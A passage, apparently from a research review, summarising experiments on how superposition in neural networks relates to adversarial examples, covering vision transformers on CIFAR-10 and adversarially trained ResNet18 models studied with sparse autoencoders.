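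Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the ten class scores. They used the last layer's weights to predict how much each attack would affect the classes not involved in it, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. The correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. When there was no narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the pattern of the attacks, not how easily they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

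Gorton and Lewis tested the opposite direction, whether robustness affects superposition. In small networks, adversarial training reduced superposition, and a network trained without it had about twice as much interference between features. They then studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks increased the number of active features from 126 to 351.

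Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation for the more accurate descriptions, but excessive invariance could be one. Adversarial training can make a network ignore part of its input, and the remaining activity may be easier to describe even if the features overlap as much as before. An experiment that changed superposition directly would help settle this, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do so in a full-sized network.
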